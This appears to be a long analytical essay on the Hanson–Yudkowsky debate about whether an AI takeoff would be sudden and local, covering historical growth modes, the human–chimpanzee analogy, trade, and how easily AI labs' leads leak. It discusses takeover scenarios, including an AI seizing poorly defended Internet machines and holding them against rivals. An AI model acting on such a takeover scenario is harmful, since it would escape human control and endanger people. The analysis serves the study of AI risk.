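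Retention over generations works the other way round. Raising r from 0 to 0.01 adds 1% to the stock, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.99 multiplies it by 99. So whether humans have already had most of the gain from sharing knowledge depends on which kind of sharing matters most. Yudkowsky said his own example depended on the details of its assumptions. He also asked why the printing press seemed to bring larger returns than speech or writing if speech had been the one great threshold. One possible explanation is that the last few per cent of retention matter most, since printing made books much harder to lose.

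He thought the case was weaker for another supposed threshold, general intelligence. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so nothing smarter is possible. Yudkowsky answered that many people try and fail to learn linear algebra. With endless patience and paper, such a person could carry out by hand every step of a program that simulates a great mathematician, and still not understand the subject. A mind that can in principle compute anything can still lack the right concepts for some problems.

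In 2020 the philosopher Magnus Vinding published a version of the argument that Yudkowsky had been answering. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* describes the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a step from zero to one, which can happen only once. Humans have symbolic language and technology that improves over generations, and chimpanzees have neither. Similarly, physicists can improve their forecasts of planetary motion, but no improvement compares with going from no physics to physics. Vinding also stressed that the leap came mostly between early and modern humans, through culture, and is therefore weak evidence of what a better brain would do alone. He concluded that the analogy makes people overestimate the chance of a local takeoff.

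His historical point is strong, and the archaeology of the last 300,000 years supports it. The claim that the step cannot recur is less secure, because it depends on how one describes the step. Going from no writing to writing was also a step from zero to one, and so was going from no computers to computers. Yudkowsky had observed that every gain is one-time in this sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but new inventions keep coming. He accepted that humans had crossed real thresholds, but he doubted that so young a species was already 99% of the way past them and was extremely sceptical that no large ones remained. Humans cannot copy a skill directly from one head to another, rewrite their own mental procedures or add more brain, and gaining any of these abilities would be a step from zero to one.

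Vinding also used chess to question the claim that humans occupy a narrow band of ability with vast room above it. Players are rated in Elo points, and the difference between two ratings predicts the results of their games. A beginner has about 300 points, and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cited estimates of about 3600 for perfect play, which makes the gap between a beginner and Carlsen more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. Computers took over four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

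But with a gap of 700 points, Carlsen would score less than two points in a hundred games on average. Players also draw more as they approach perfect play, which limits Elo gaps near the top however much their understanding differs. Chess has a ceiling, and nobody knows whether science or engineering has one anywhere near human ability.

In the model, the share of knowledge that a society keeps cannot exceed 1. With libraries and computers, ours loses little of what it writes down, so there is little left to gain from better retention. Hanson and Vinding have the most reason to call this part of the human advantage unrepeatable. The other part, b, is the amount of new knowledge that people get out of what they already have, and it has no such limit. A further gain might come from raising b, which a better mind or more ordinary minds working together could do. Yudkowsky conceded that raw growth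 records can hardly confirm or refute the claim that a gain was one-time.

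## Does the rise of humans belong in a series with farming and industry?

Hanson thought the rise of humans belonged with farming and industry because he classified great changes by their effect on the rate of growth. He saw history as a few long periods of roughly steady exponential growth, which he called growth modes, separated by short transitions to a much faster rate. In his view, the arrival of humans was one of these transitions, and farming and industry brought the next two. If he was right, there are several precedents for forecasting the effects of AI, and the step from ape to human deserves no special weight among them.

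### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output spanning two million years. Most came from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had worked out past output from estimates of past population. Until the last century or two, people lived close to subsistence, so extra output mostly fed extra people, and output and population grew together.

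Hanson first added several exponential curves together, one for each mode. The sum matched the data well only if he included a mode with a doubling time of 58 years, between farming and industry, which he found hard to interpret. He preferred a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity combination, which joins an old mode x and a new mode y as

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

With a = 1 the two modes add up. A larger a makes the switch to the new mode sharper, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and a = 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation was that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry.

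The table gives the doubling times from this version and the round starting dates from Hanson's June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*.

| Mode | Began | What doubled | Doubling time | Speedup over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | about 600 million years ago | largest animal brain | 34 million years | |
| Humans (hunting) | about 2 million years ago | world output | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
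| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | world output | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 200 years ago | world output | 6.3 years on the curve, about 15 in practice | about 145 times, or 60 |

Industry has two figures because Hanson's curve treats the Industrial Revolution as unfinished. World output was doubling about every 15 years, and the curve has growth speeding up further, towards a doubling every 6.3 years.

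No economy existed before humans, so for that era Hanson used the size of the largest animal brain. Fossils suggest that the mass M of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and that brain size relative to M^(2/3) doubled about every 50 million years. Brain size therefore grew by

1/50 + (2/3)·(1/70) ≈ 1/34

of a doubling every million years.

Hanson suggested that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. A new mode can also exist for a long time before it affects total output. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. Hanson took this as a weak hint that the industrial mode was a new, science-like way of creating and spreading knowledge.

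### A week to a month

Hanson's forecast depends on the assumption that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which he wrote in 2008, he put the speedup at about 250 times for farming and 60 times for industry. If another transition followed the same pattern, he wrote, the world economy would soon double in somewhere between a week and a month. His figures give a slightly different answer:

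15 years ≈ 780 weeks

780 / 250 ≈ 3 weeks

780 / 60 = 13 weeks

That is three weeks to three months. He may have started from the doubling time of 6.3 years on his earlier curve, which gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks. The difference matters little to the argument, because nobody has seen growth at any of these rates.

Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by counting the doublings in each era. The hunting economy doubled about nine times and the farming economy about seven. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times, so another transition seemed overdue. If the industrial economy lasts for sixteen doublings, as the era of brain growth did, the next transition would come around 2075. He expected it to be quick. If it were as gradual, relative to the speed of growth, as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change,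 and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

Hanson thought the most likely cause of explosive growth was a machine that could do most human mental work. Improving a single sector would have too small an effect. He noted that manufacturing accounted for less than 10% of American output, whereas wages made up about two thirds of all income in rich countries. Machines that matched human workers would be enough, because firms could copy them far faster than parents can raise children. So Hanson's forecast did not require AI to be smarter than people or to improve itself.

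### What the series implies about chimpanzees

On these figures, the arrival of humans was a rare event, but the speedup it brought was not unusually large for such events. It made growth about 150 times faster, and farming brought a bigger speedup. Farming and industry are not generally attributed to better brains, so a speedup of this size doesn't seem to require one.

Humans also did not suddenly become more numerous. Hanson started the human mode with about 10,000 protohumans. If their population doubled every 224,000 years, it initially grew by about 0.03%, or three people, a century. After a million years there would have been some 220,000 of them, roughly as many as there are chimpanzees in the wild today. Hanson expected the next transition to work similarly, changing the growth rate "rather than capabilities directly". This fits his view that the human brain mainly helped knowledge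 to spread, a benefit that builds up slowly.

The weakest part of this argument is the factor of 150, which compares the growth of the largest animal brain with the growth of the human economy. Hanson acknowledged that the two are not directly comparable. If we use population for both, the earlier growth rate is close to zero, because an ape species fills its habitat and then stops growing, so dividing by it gives no useful speedup. We could use brain size instead. Brains in the human lineage tripled in about two million years, doubling roughly every 1.3 million years, which is about 27 times faster than Hanson's trend. But this comparison is also unfair, because a single lineage can easily change faster than the record for all animals. We therefore can't tell from these numbers whether the human jump was ordinary.

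The dates don't fit the chimpanzee argument well either. Hanson's human mode begins about four million years after the human and chimpanzee lines separated, and more than a million years before stone tools show clear signs of accumulating knowledge. If steady growth did start two million years ago, the accumulation that archaeologists can see came too late to have started it. More probably, the mode begins there because Hanson's earliest population estimate is for that date.

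### Meta-level determinism

Yudkowsky's June 2008 essay had sorted the same history differently, by whether an innovation reached the meta level, the process that does the designing. Hanson answered within the day, in a post called *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*. He took Yudkowsky to be claiming that the growth of capability depends mostly on three levels of innovation, listed here from the most to the least important:

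1. The dominant process that does the designing, which may be natural selection, human brains with culture, or a full AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's).
2. Improvements to the workings of that process, such as cells and sex in biology, or writing and science among humans.
3. Ordinary innovations that open the way to others.

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had given no theoretical argument for this ranking, but he thought it could be tested. If it was right, the largest increases in the rate of growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, much smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science, and still smaller ones with everything else.

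Hanson looked first at the fossil record. One list of its most dramatic events has the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria 3.5 billion, single cells with a nucleus 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction 1.1 billion and many-celled animals 0.6 billion. He thought that perhaps two of the five belong on the second level and none on the first, and that the start of human culture is nowhere near as noticeable. Commenters replied that humans are very noticeable. One pointed out that North America's large animals disappeared at about the time people arrived, and another that nobody has found pottery or particle colliders from before human culture.

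This test is weak for other reasons too. Natural selection must have begun before there were any cells to fossilise, so its beginning could not have left a fossil. Fossils also record body shapes, which reveal little about how fast capability was growing. Hanson claimed only that the record did not strongly support Yudkowsky's ranking.

Hanson had more confidence in the recent data. Yudkowsky's ranking implies that the arrival of humans was a much stronger change than farming or industry, and that writing and science caused those two. Hanson found the three changes about equal. He also argued that few early farmers could write, and that what people wrote did not help farming much. He thought people had slowly learned more about managing plants and animals until they could live in one place. The first farmers preceded the first writing by thousands of years, which strengthens his point. Scientific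 thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect, and he guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which needed a larger and denser economy.

Hanson accepted that innovations closer to the meta level are probably stronger, other things being equal. But if this is only a loose tendency, an AI's ability to rewrite itself might not matter much, because the AI might lack the wisdom to make useful changes.

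### Wolves and farmers

In a comment on the post, reprinted in the debate's e-book, Yudkowsky said he felt "perhaps a bit overinterpreted" and that farming hadn't crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations. In his view, the discovery that sown seeds grow had no direct importance for optimization. It replaced well-fed hunter-gatherers with perhaps a hundred times as many badly fed farmers, who may have thought slightly worse than their ancestors. Eventually the farmers grew a surplus, tax collectors stole it, and governments, cities and specialised professions followed. People in the cities then invented writing. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he traced writing to records of debt instead, but in both accounts farming mattered because of what it led to.

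Hanson responded by asking why anyone should worry that a future change at the meta level will cause a great speedup, if changes at that level did not cause the past ones.

Yudkowsky replied in a November post, "Observing Optimization", that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy a day and is 20% better at hunting, it will replace the old kind. But the number of rabbits limits how much the wolves can eat, so the land will support fewer wolves than before, even though their design has improved. Better weapons may have had a similar effect on humans. Yudkowsky wanted to measure how fast a process finds better designs, for instance by how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one when conditions change. He allowed that knowledge eventually turns into power, but only "at the tail end of a very long process".

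In his next post, Yudkowsky broke the speed of optimization into three parts: how many good improvements lie close to the current design, how many resources the search can use, and how efficiently it uses them. Population affects only the resources. For one kind of evolution he guessed, without doing the mathematics, that speed rises with the logarithm of the population, so a hundredfold increase from 4 million creatures to 400 million would raise it by only about 30%. He also argued that the historical record seems to contradict the ranking Hanson attributed to him because changes to the meta level are so rare that most of what we see comes from one ordinary innovation opening the way to another. But he was unsure whether cells and DNA counted as changes to the meta level, and joked that his abstractions were already breaking down.

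The wolves show that numbers are a poor measure of design, but they also create a difficulty for Yudkowsky. If better minds take a very long time to produce visible power, the human case is a poor precedent for a sudden takeover. An AI that thinks a million times faster might go through the same process quickly, but that conclusion rests on the speed of computers, not on human evolution. Yudkowsky also offered no way to measure the speed of optimization in the past, so nobody can check whether the human jump was larger than farming on his scale.

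### One class of events or two

Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson nearly assumed his conclusion by his choice of events to compare. Yudkowsky wrote that he himself would compare the start of recursive self-improvement only with the dawn of life, and only to judge how large an event it would be. He thought farming set too low a standard. When Hanson brought up Engelbart's team, Yudkowsky asked how it differed from the two earlier takeovers that succeeded, adding that he did not mean farming or industry. He presumably meant the first replicator and human brains.

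Hanson replied that his list was not arbitrary. He argued that a self-improving AI, as Yudkowsky described it, is a system whose ability depends on its knowledge and whose growth suddenly speeds up because it has found a stronger feedback loop. Economists have studied other such systems for decades. Hanson's class is based on a result that historians can observe, while Yudkowsky's depends on a judgement about causes. The choice between them largely determines whether humans look like one example among several or one of only two earlier takeovers.

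Yudkowsky's best example against the wider class was a hypothetical series of pills, each of which adds five IQ points. If the pills were the next big invention, he could believe that the economy would double about every seven years. He could not believe that the same forecast, a doubling every month, would be right both for the pills and for an AI that redesigns itself. He thought it had to be far too fast for the pills and far too slow for the AI.

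Hanson answered that his forecast was unconditional. It averaged over the possible next big innovations, and he did not claim that they would all produce the same rate. He added that neither he nor Yudkowsky had said that full AGI would come next, so their estimates did not yet conflict. This is a good defence, but it makes his forecast less useful in the debate, because an average over all candidates is weak evidence about the particular one they were arguing about.

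### The Lucas critique

In his 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky used the Lucas critique to challenge the outside view. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in past economic data can break down when a government changes its policy, because the people who produced the pattern respond to the change. In the 1970s, for example, governments that accepted higher inflation in the hope of lower unemployment got both inflation and unemployment. To predict what a new policy will do, economists need to know how people make decisions, which they call the microfoundations of the pattern. Yudkowsky similarly proposed to study how much extra thinking ability a mind gets by investing in its own improvement, instead of looking for past events similar to the rise of AI.

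Yudkowsky expected a break in the growth trend for the same reason he had given in 2008, that people could not use the gains from agriculture, science or computers to build better brains, and an AI could. He attributed the opposite view to Hanson, noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. On that view, growth has stayed roughly exponential in a world already full of clever people who reinvest their gains, so there is no reason to expect silicon minds to change that.

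Yudkowsky again used Fermi's atomic pile, this time to show how a pattern can hide its cause. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the pile's intensity doubled as slowly as every two minutes only because the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had alone given a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Nobody could have learned this from a graph of the pile's earlier behaviour, and Fermi was safe because he understood neutrons. Yudkowsky said he did not intend an argument by analogy, and admitted that nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood uranium.

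His objection works well against someone who extends a single trend, such as a doubling of output every 15 years, into a world where machines do the research. It is weaker against Hanson, because farming and industry each replaced the main source of earlier growth, so his series already consists of changes in causes. Hanson extrapolates the size of these breaks, and a critic has to explain why the next one should differ in size. Yudkowsky's explanation is that AI will change the thinker as well as what it knows. Among the transitions in Hanson's series since animal brains appeared, only the arrival of humans may have done that, and Hanson's data are worst for that transition.

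### How good are the numbers?

Hanson had only two estimates of the human population before 10,000 BC. These were about 10,000 people two million years ago, from genetic evidence, and about half a million some 750,000 years ago. Together with the four million people alive when farming began, they fit steady growth, with the population doubling roughly every 220,000 years in the earlier stretch and every 250,000 in the later one. But three points are too few to rule out booms and collapses between them. The geneticists whose work he used said only that they could not reject exponential growth, which does not show that it happened. Later figures are rough too. An essay published by Open Philanthropy notes that ancient China and Rome held censuses, but that scholars otherwise form rough ideas from the available evidence.

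The model is also strange if taken literally. If the farming economy has always doubled every 909 years, it had less than one farmer before about 25,000 BC and must have existed in some even smaller form two million years ago. Hanson's idea that a mode needs a minimum scale avoids this problem, but then the formula is a convenient description of the data and doesn't explain what happened.

Even a perfect series would support only a loose forecast, because there are so few transitions. Suppose, roughly as Hanson did, that the speedup at each transition is a random draw from one fixed distribution. After two draws, 60 and 250, the next has only a one-in-three chance of landing between them. Adding the arrival of humans as a third draw raises the chance that the next lands within the range of the others to one in two.

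Hanson's forecast also changed with how he fitted the curves. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In 2000, the simple sum of curves gave a range of 2.6 weeks to four years, while the version he preferred gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. By December of that year, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. The four-year upper limits came from counting the puzzling 58-year mode as a separate transition.

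Hanson tested the models on data that ended in 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred version predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020.

Other economists have drawn a smooth curve through much the same history. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used an equation in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

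growth rate of y = s · y^B

Here y is world output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster, for example because more people have more ideas that everyone can use. Roodman put B at 0.55, using estimates going back to 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output then makes growth 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times faster, so each doubling takes 68% as long as the last. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. The next three doublings would take about 13, 9 and 6 years. All future doublings together would take about 41 years, after which the equation gives infinite output. Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks, has a median date of 2047.

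Roodman called this outcome crazy, and took it as a sign that the world economy may be much less stable than its steady growth over two centuries suggests. On his graph, farming and industry are "gentle undulations" around a straight line. Hanson had tried such a curve in 2000 and rejected it, because its average error was 10%, against less than 2% for his own models, and it reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's version works better because it allows shocks to move the economy off the curve for a long time. Hanson's preferred model has also been inaccurate since 2000. Projected forward from his published numbers, it has world output growing by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, when output only doubled.

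The smooth curve is also in doubt. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports that several datasets on growth before modern times, including archaeological ones, offer very little support for steady acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether forecasters should rely on the acceleration of the distant past or the stagnant growth of recent decades.

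If Roodman's curve is right, the rise of humans was a slow stretch of one long acceleration, so neither side can use it as a separate transition. A growing population found more ideas, and those ideas supported more people, which resembles Hanson's account of culture. The equation also has the shape Yudkowsky expected of a mind that uses its improvements to improve itself further, but it describes the whole world economy and does not show whether one project would leave the rest behind.

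Hanson put the chance that the series would not continue at between a quarter and a half, so the series alone cannot support his estimate of a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly take over. He also needed reasons to think that no project would pull ahead alone, and he drew them from how innovators gain and lose their lead.

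## Would the first AI with a better design keep its advantage to itself?

An invention can change the world without making its inventor powerful. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450, but in 1455 he lost his workshop to his financier. By 1500 printers were working in more than two hundred European towns. Other people got most of the benefit of printing because they could study the books, hire men who knew the trade and build their own presses.

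The claim that an AI takeoff would be local is separate from the claim that it would be sudden. The gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees is evidence about how much a change in design can matter. Chimpanzees got none of the benefit, which is evidence about locality, but this applies to AI only if a barrier like the one between species separates AI projects from each other.

### Why chimpanzees could not copy

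In a comment under *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson asked what would stop future innovations from spreading by imitation and conversation, as human innovations have. He argued that useful genes rarely cross between species, so chimpanzees had no way to acquire the key brain improvements that early humans had stumbled on. Those improvements could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among humans, differences of language and custom slow the spread of innovations, but enough gets through to limit what the first group with a new idea can gain.

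Hanson had worked out his reasoning two years before the debate. In June 2006, Yudkowsky sent a mailing list a draft chapter on the risks of AI. In *Two draft papers*, Hanson (2006) replied that he got stuck on the idea of one fairly isolated AI rising suddenly from negligible to overwhelming power. He proposed that when knowledge accumulates in many small pieces that fit together, growth happens in the largest system that can share the pieces. For genes, that system is mainly the species, because a single family's improvements are small compared with what it receives from everyone else through sex. For human know-how, the system is everyone who can talk, copy and trade.

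On this rule, an AI whose discoveries others can copy or buy is one more contributor to a larger system. To grow alone, it would need a far more effective way of producing knowledge and would have to share that knowledge internally far more easily than with outsiders. Hanson pointed out that people already partly meet the condition about sharing, since ideas move within one head much more easily than between heads. Yet most innovation comes from ideas that many people have shared, because one person invents so little. He concluded that a modest advantage in internal sharing would not be enough.

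The argument is weakest where it compares an AI to one person. An AI that runs as a million fast copies, all able to read each other's notes, is more like a research community. Hanson's rule still applies, but it is only a comparison between how much the AI discovers by itself and how much it could learn from everyone else. If the AI discovers more by itself, it loses little by working in isolation.

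### What the first farmers and factory owners gained

In his June 2008 post *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson then estimated how much early adopters had gained in the past by counting their descendants. He noted that at times a few thousand people at most gave rise to everyone now alive, and that later waves of explorers from Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. When farming spread through Europe, Africa and Bali, only about 20 to 50% of the later population came from invading farmers, and the rest came from locals who learned to farm in time. Western Europe, where industry later began, had about 18% of the world's people in 1500. Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of living people descend from them, so by his estimate their share had grown less than 2.5 times.

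The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, he suggested that the advantage had shrunk because people had become better at sharing information and had come to depend on one another over larger areas. When groups cannot share information, a new idea spreads mainly as the people who have it replace everyone else. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to its trading partners in Western Europe, while the region as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders.

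His other reason was the number of generations that fit into one doubling of the economy. On his growth figures, and with 25 years to a generation, the hunting economy took about 9,000 generations to double, the farming economy 36, and the industrial economy less than one. If the first movers leave 1% more surviving children per generation than their neighbours for one doubling time, their numbers in the farming economy grow by a factor of 1.01³⁶, or about 1.4, relative to the neighbours. Over the hunting economy's 9,000 generations, they replace everyone. Hanson noted that this explanation is sensitive to the length of a generation, which AI would change drastically. If an AI can copy itself in an hour and the economy doubles in a week, 168 generations fit into a doubling, more than in the farming era.

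His farming figure is out of date, because he wrote before geneticists could read DNA from many ancient skeletons. In 2015 Iain Mathieson and colleagues found that Europe's early farmers got about 90% of their ancestry from a population like the early farmers of Anatolia, in modern Turkey. So in Europe, at least, the newcomers largely replaced the hunters at first, although hunter ancestry later recovered somewhat. Farming also arose independently in several parts of the world, including China, Mexico and New Guinea, so no single group had it to itself.

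A reader of Hanson's post objected that what matters is inequality in power, which counting descendants doesn't measure. Hanson had acknowledged that Europeans gained more in income than in numbers. The historian Philip Hoffman estimates that Europeans conquered 84% of the globe between 1492 and 1914. They started well before industrialisation but finished with industrial weapons. But latecomers could catch up if they stayed independent long enough to learn. Japan began to industrialise in earnest only after 1868, hired foreign engineers, bought foreign machines and defeated Russia in 1905. Hanson's trend is therefore good evidence that later innovations leaked more, but poor evidence that one group's lead had become safe for everyone else, because Europeans built empires with a far smaller lead than the one Yudkowsky feared.

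### Friendliness Factors

In "Friendliness Factors" (16 November 2008, reprinted in his e-book with Yudkowsky), Hanson imagined several firms racing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed fifteen things that affect how far ahead the best product ends up. The gap widens when some firms start with more resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when a firm can cheaply seize something valuable and defend it. It narrows when firms need each other's supplies, own shares in each other or can each find a niche.

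Three of the factors bear directly on chimpanzees and AI:

- **Information leaks.** The more that competitors learn about each other's work, the more they copy the best of it.
- **Shared standards.** Competitors who build things in similar ways can understand what leaks out and use it.
- **Lumpy design.** If quality depends on a few crucial choices, whoever gets them right is far ahead. If it depends on thousands of small ones, competitors end up closer together.

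None of the human advantages spread to apes, and the crucial changes were genetic, so the gap could grow as large as the human design allowed. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced smaller gaps mainly because information had come to spread more easily, partly thanks to shared standards.

Lumpiness connects this list to the argument from small changes. If one small insight makes an AI vastly more capable, the project that has it leaps ahead. But such an insight is also easy to steal, because a departing employee can remember it. The lead is therefore fragile unless something prevents leaks as thoroughly as the species barrier did. A lead built on ten thousand small refinements is harder to gain but also harder for a rival to copy.

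Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some. He gave most weight to the advantage of having won before and to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He believed these explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson was not sure what recursivity meant and didn't see why AIs should gain more from earlier wins than human teams with good tools. Yudkowsky also noted that although many users can run the same design at once, only one can occupy a given computer. An AI that took over the Internet's poorly defended machines might then defend them against other AIs, leaving latecomers who copied its design with nothing to run it on.

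### When trade stops paying

Hanson also asked why an AI with better ideas would not sell them, or trade with the rest of the world instead of fighting it. Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs traded improvements among themselves, people could not install "an improved cortical algorithm" or faster neurons. He argued that anyone with the technology to rebuild a living brain that thoroughly could build a better one from scratch with the same effort. He compared this to the species barrier, which people can now cross by deliberately moving genes, as scientists have done between humans and marmosets. Humans needed a very large technological lead to do this, and apes played no part in moving the genes.

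In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", posted on 3 December, Yudkowsky compared humans in an economy of AIs to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. The Believer in his dialogue had already said that what a chimpanzee can offer in return isn't worth the effort of explaining an idea to it, and here he applied the same reasoning to people dealing with AIs. Yudkowsky wrote that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage implies that unemployment should not exist. It exists partly because employers must train people, supervise them and check their work.

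Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or carry out 100 tests in an hour, and a person can produce one design or carry out ten tests. The AI is better at both. But in the time the AI takes to do one test, it could have made a whole design, while the person could have made only a tenth of one. Both can therefore gain if the person does tests for the AI in exchange for designs.

For an hour of the person's work the AI gets ten tests, which would have taken it six minutes. The person will accept anything above one design, since that is what the hour would otherwise have produced, and one design takes the AI 0.6 minutes. The AI therefore gains at most 5.4 minutes, from which it must take the time it spends explaining the tests and checking the results. If s is the time saved, p the time needed to produce the payment and c the time spent on communication, trade pays only when

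s − p − c > 0

| AI's speed | Saves (s) | Pays at least (p) | Explains and checks (c) | Most it can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 min | 0.6 min | 0 | 5.4 min |
| As above | 6 min | 0.6 min | 3 min | 2.4 min |
| As above | 6 min | 0.6 min | 6 min | loses 0.6 min |
| Ten times faster | 0.6 min | 0.06 min | 3 min | loses 2.5 min |

In the last row, the person is as productive as before and the explanation takes no longer, but the AI can do the whole job in less time than the explanation takes. Ricardo's law still holds for production costs, but it leaves out the time spent dealing with the other party.

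Yudkowsky wrote that nobody who thinks thousands of times faster than people will spend a subjective year explaining an idea to a human in exchange for a slow guess that is probably wrong. This overstates the problem, since a computer can do other work while a slow listener reads, and only the effort it puts into the explanation counts. Software can also reuse an explanation for any number of listeners, and one lesson may serve for years of work. If explaining takes three minutes once and checking takes one minute per hour of work, the slower AI in the table gains 4.4 minutes from every later hour, so it recovers the time spent on the lesson within the first. As with the chimpanzee that smashes the laboratory, roughly speaking, the trade fails permanently only when checking alone takes more effort than the work is worth.

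Ricardo's law also compares trade only with leaving the other party alone. A much stronger party can instead take the other's land, energy or computers, and may gain more that way than by trading. Humans cleared the forests where chimpanzees lived, and mostly did not trade with them or fight them.

### One AI project against another

The comparison with apes has held up fairly well so far, but it has been about the gap between people and AIs. Whether a foom would be local depends on the gap between one AI project and its rivals, who also have fast computers and people who understand the field. Unlike a chimpanzee, which could do nothing with knowledge of a better brain, a rival that learns of a better design can put it into its next system.

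Yudkowsky knew that he needed a barrier here too, and argued that AI designs were varied enough to provide one. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it. Each then records whatever it learns about apples in terms of its own concept, so neither can use the other's knowledge without a specially designed common language. He thought the same sort of barrier would keep programs with different designs from trading changes to their source code. As evidence, he pointed out that in 2008 nobody starting an AI program bought ready-made knowledge to plug into it. They got some raw data and had the program learn everything from scratch.

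Yudkowsky accepted that AIs smart enough to understand AI theory could trade major insights. But he thought this would require many such AIs to exist before any sudden takeoff, and he doubted the field would get that far without one.

Hanson answered on 6 December in "Shared AI Wins". He observed that new technologies begin in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settle on a few. He thought researchers at conferences were trying incompatible approaches because the field was young and they wanted to write papers. He expected commercial developers to work harder to match standards, and loners who started from scratch to lose to groups that could share improvements. He had already said that he expected worldwide jumps rather than local ones, unless the barriers to sharing turned out to be more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than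 those around farming and industry.

Hanson's forecast about standards has been more accurate. Most leading language models now use variants of one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Developers routinely download trained models and adapt them, and by late 2024 the site Hugging Face offered more than a million. This is close to the trade in ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky looked for in 2008 and did not find.

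Yudkowsky was right that the private concepts inside two differently built systems do not match, but developers can transfer skills without translating those concepts. In distillation, they train one model on another's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which solved 79.8% of the problems on a difficult mathematics competition. The company then took another firm's 32-billion-parameter model, which had a different design, and trained it on examples that R1 had written. The smaller model solved 72.6%, so much of R1's new skill had transferred to a different design.

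R1 also shows how quickly a rival can follow. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model trained to reason at length before answering. It described the method only in outline and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead. About four months after the preview, DeepSeek matched the finished o1 on several tests and published both its method and its model.

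In late 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about a year, with lags of 5 to 22 months on particular tests. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. Early in 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. These figures are not directly comparable, because they cover different models and use different measures. Leads at the top have also been short. GPT-4 kept first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, and since then first place has usually changed hands within months.

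These lags probably understate the true leads, because they are measured between public releases and a company may have a model long before it releases it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. A follower that trains on a leader's answers may also do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work.

People also carry knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, all eight researchers who introduced the transformer left Google, and Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI in 2025. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

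### Reasons the leaks might stop

A reader of Hanson's June 2008 post objected that farming and industrial machinery were too easy to copy to keep secret, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. Companies now reveal less about their models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method, citing competition and safety. Distillation trains one model on another's answers, and developers have begun to police access to those answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is accurate, rivals can collect a large amount of material from a leading model, which gives its developer a reason to restrict access.

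The surest way for a company to prevent distillation is to use its best model only internally. It would give up the revenue from selling the model, but might accept that if the model did enough valuable research. Automating research would also reduce leaks through hiring, because fewer employees would know how the latest system works and a rival could not hire the AI. Such secrecy can last. Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm, has kept the methods of its main fund secret since 1988, even though it trades in public markets against competitors who want to know them. A rival that knew what to build might also lack the computers to build it. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 to create that kind of obstacle.

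How much a lead is worth also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If its ability, measured by some quantity such as research output, doubles every T months and rivals are L months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

| Time for ability to double | Rivals six months behind | Rivals half a doubling time behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
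| 1 month | 64 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times | 1.4 times |

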